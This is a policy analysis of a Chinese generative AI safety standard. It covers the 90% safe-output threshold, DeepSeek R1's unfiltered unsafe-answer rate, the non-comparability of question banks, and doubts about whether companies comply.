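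The 90% requirement applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a company can't meet it just by putting a filter around an unsafe model, as DeepSeek's keyword-and-review system does for R1. The company has to build some of the required behaviour into the model, and the standard suggests fine-tuning on safety data or on test questions that the model gets wrong. If the company later publishes the weights, they will include the effects of that training.

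Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of DeepSeek's direct questions, well above the 10% that the standard permits. DeepSeek released R1 before the standard took effect and used different questions, so this doesn't prove that R1 would have failed. The standard sets the size and coverage of the question banks but doesn't supply the questions, so different companies' pass rates aren't directly comparable. A company that trains its model on the test questions could pass without making the model much safer.

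The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that declined every political question would fail. This may help explain why R1 usually gave a stock pro-government answer to the blocked questions in Naseh and colleagues' study instead of openly refusing, since a stock answer may not count as a refusal.

The list has no separate entry for hacking or for instructions on making chemical weapons. Questions about them could fall under terrorism or content prohibited by law, but a company could fill its question banks with other questions. A pass is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on HarmBench, as is a good score on CHiSafetyBench.

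It is also uncertain how strictly companies follow these figures. GB/T standards are formally recommended rather than mandatory, and the question banks and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference", although the 90% figure is in the main text. The standard supports the government's filing and registration process for public AI services, which gives companies a reason to comply. But CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) expresses doubt about how far they will comply while rushing to release new models.
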